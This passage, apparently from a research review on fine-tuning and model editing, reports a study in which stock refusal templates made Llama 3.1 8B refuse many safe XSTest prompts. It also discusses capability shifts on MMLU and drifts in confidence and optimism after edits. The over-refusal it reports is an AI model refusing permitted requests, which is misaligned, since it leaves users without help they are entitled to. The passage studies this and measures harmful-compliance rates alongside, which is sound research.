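Varied examples help too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples whose answers began with a stock refusal followed by an explanation. The model then answered only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. When the researchers reworded the stock refusal in 15 ways, it answered 55%, and when they kept only the explanation, 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on two tests, except that training on explanations alone raised it to 6% on one of them.

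Kim and Kim also compared the models on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Dropping the stock refusals changed the average score by less than one point in both Llama and Mistral 7B, which Kim and Kim called negligible. But on MMLU, Llama scored 5.8 points lower without the stock refusals, and Mistral scored 4.3 points higher. These differences may be due to chance variation between training runs, but a limit on the change in average score would not have revealed them.

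All of this evidence concerns refusals or standard tests of skill. It shows that protection can extend from familiar refusal prompts to unfamiliar ones, but it does not show that protecting refusals and general knowledge also protects programming, confidence or tone. Neither Wang and colleagues' general tests nor Chen and colleagues' main comparison included writing a program. Held-out tests also lose their value if an editor keeps trying new edits until one passes, because the tests have then become part of the objective.

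An objective can cover default personality if someone measures it directly. In Fafuła's share-price experiment, edited Qwen would have failed a cap of 0.02 on changes in average stated confidence, and edited Gemma would have passed. Yet Gemma's bets on rising prices had increased more than Qwen's, so optimism would need a separate cap.
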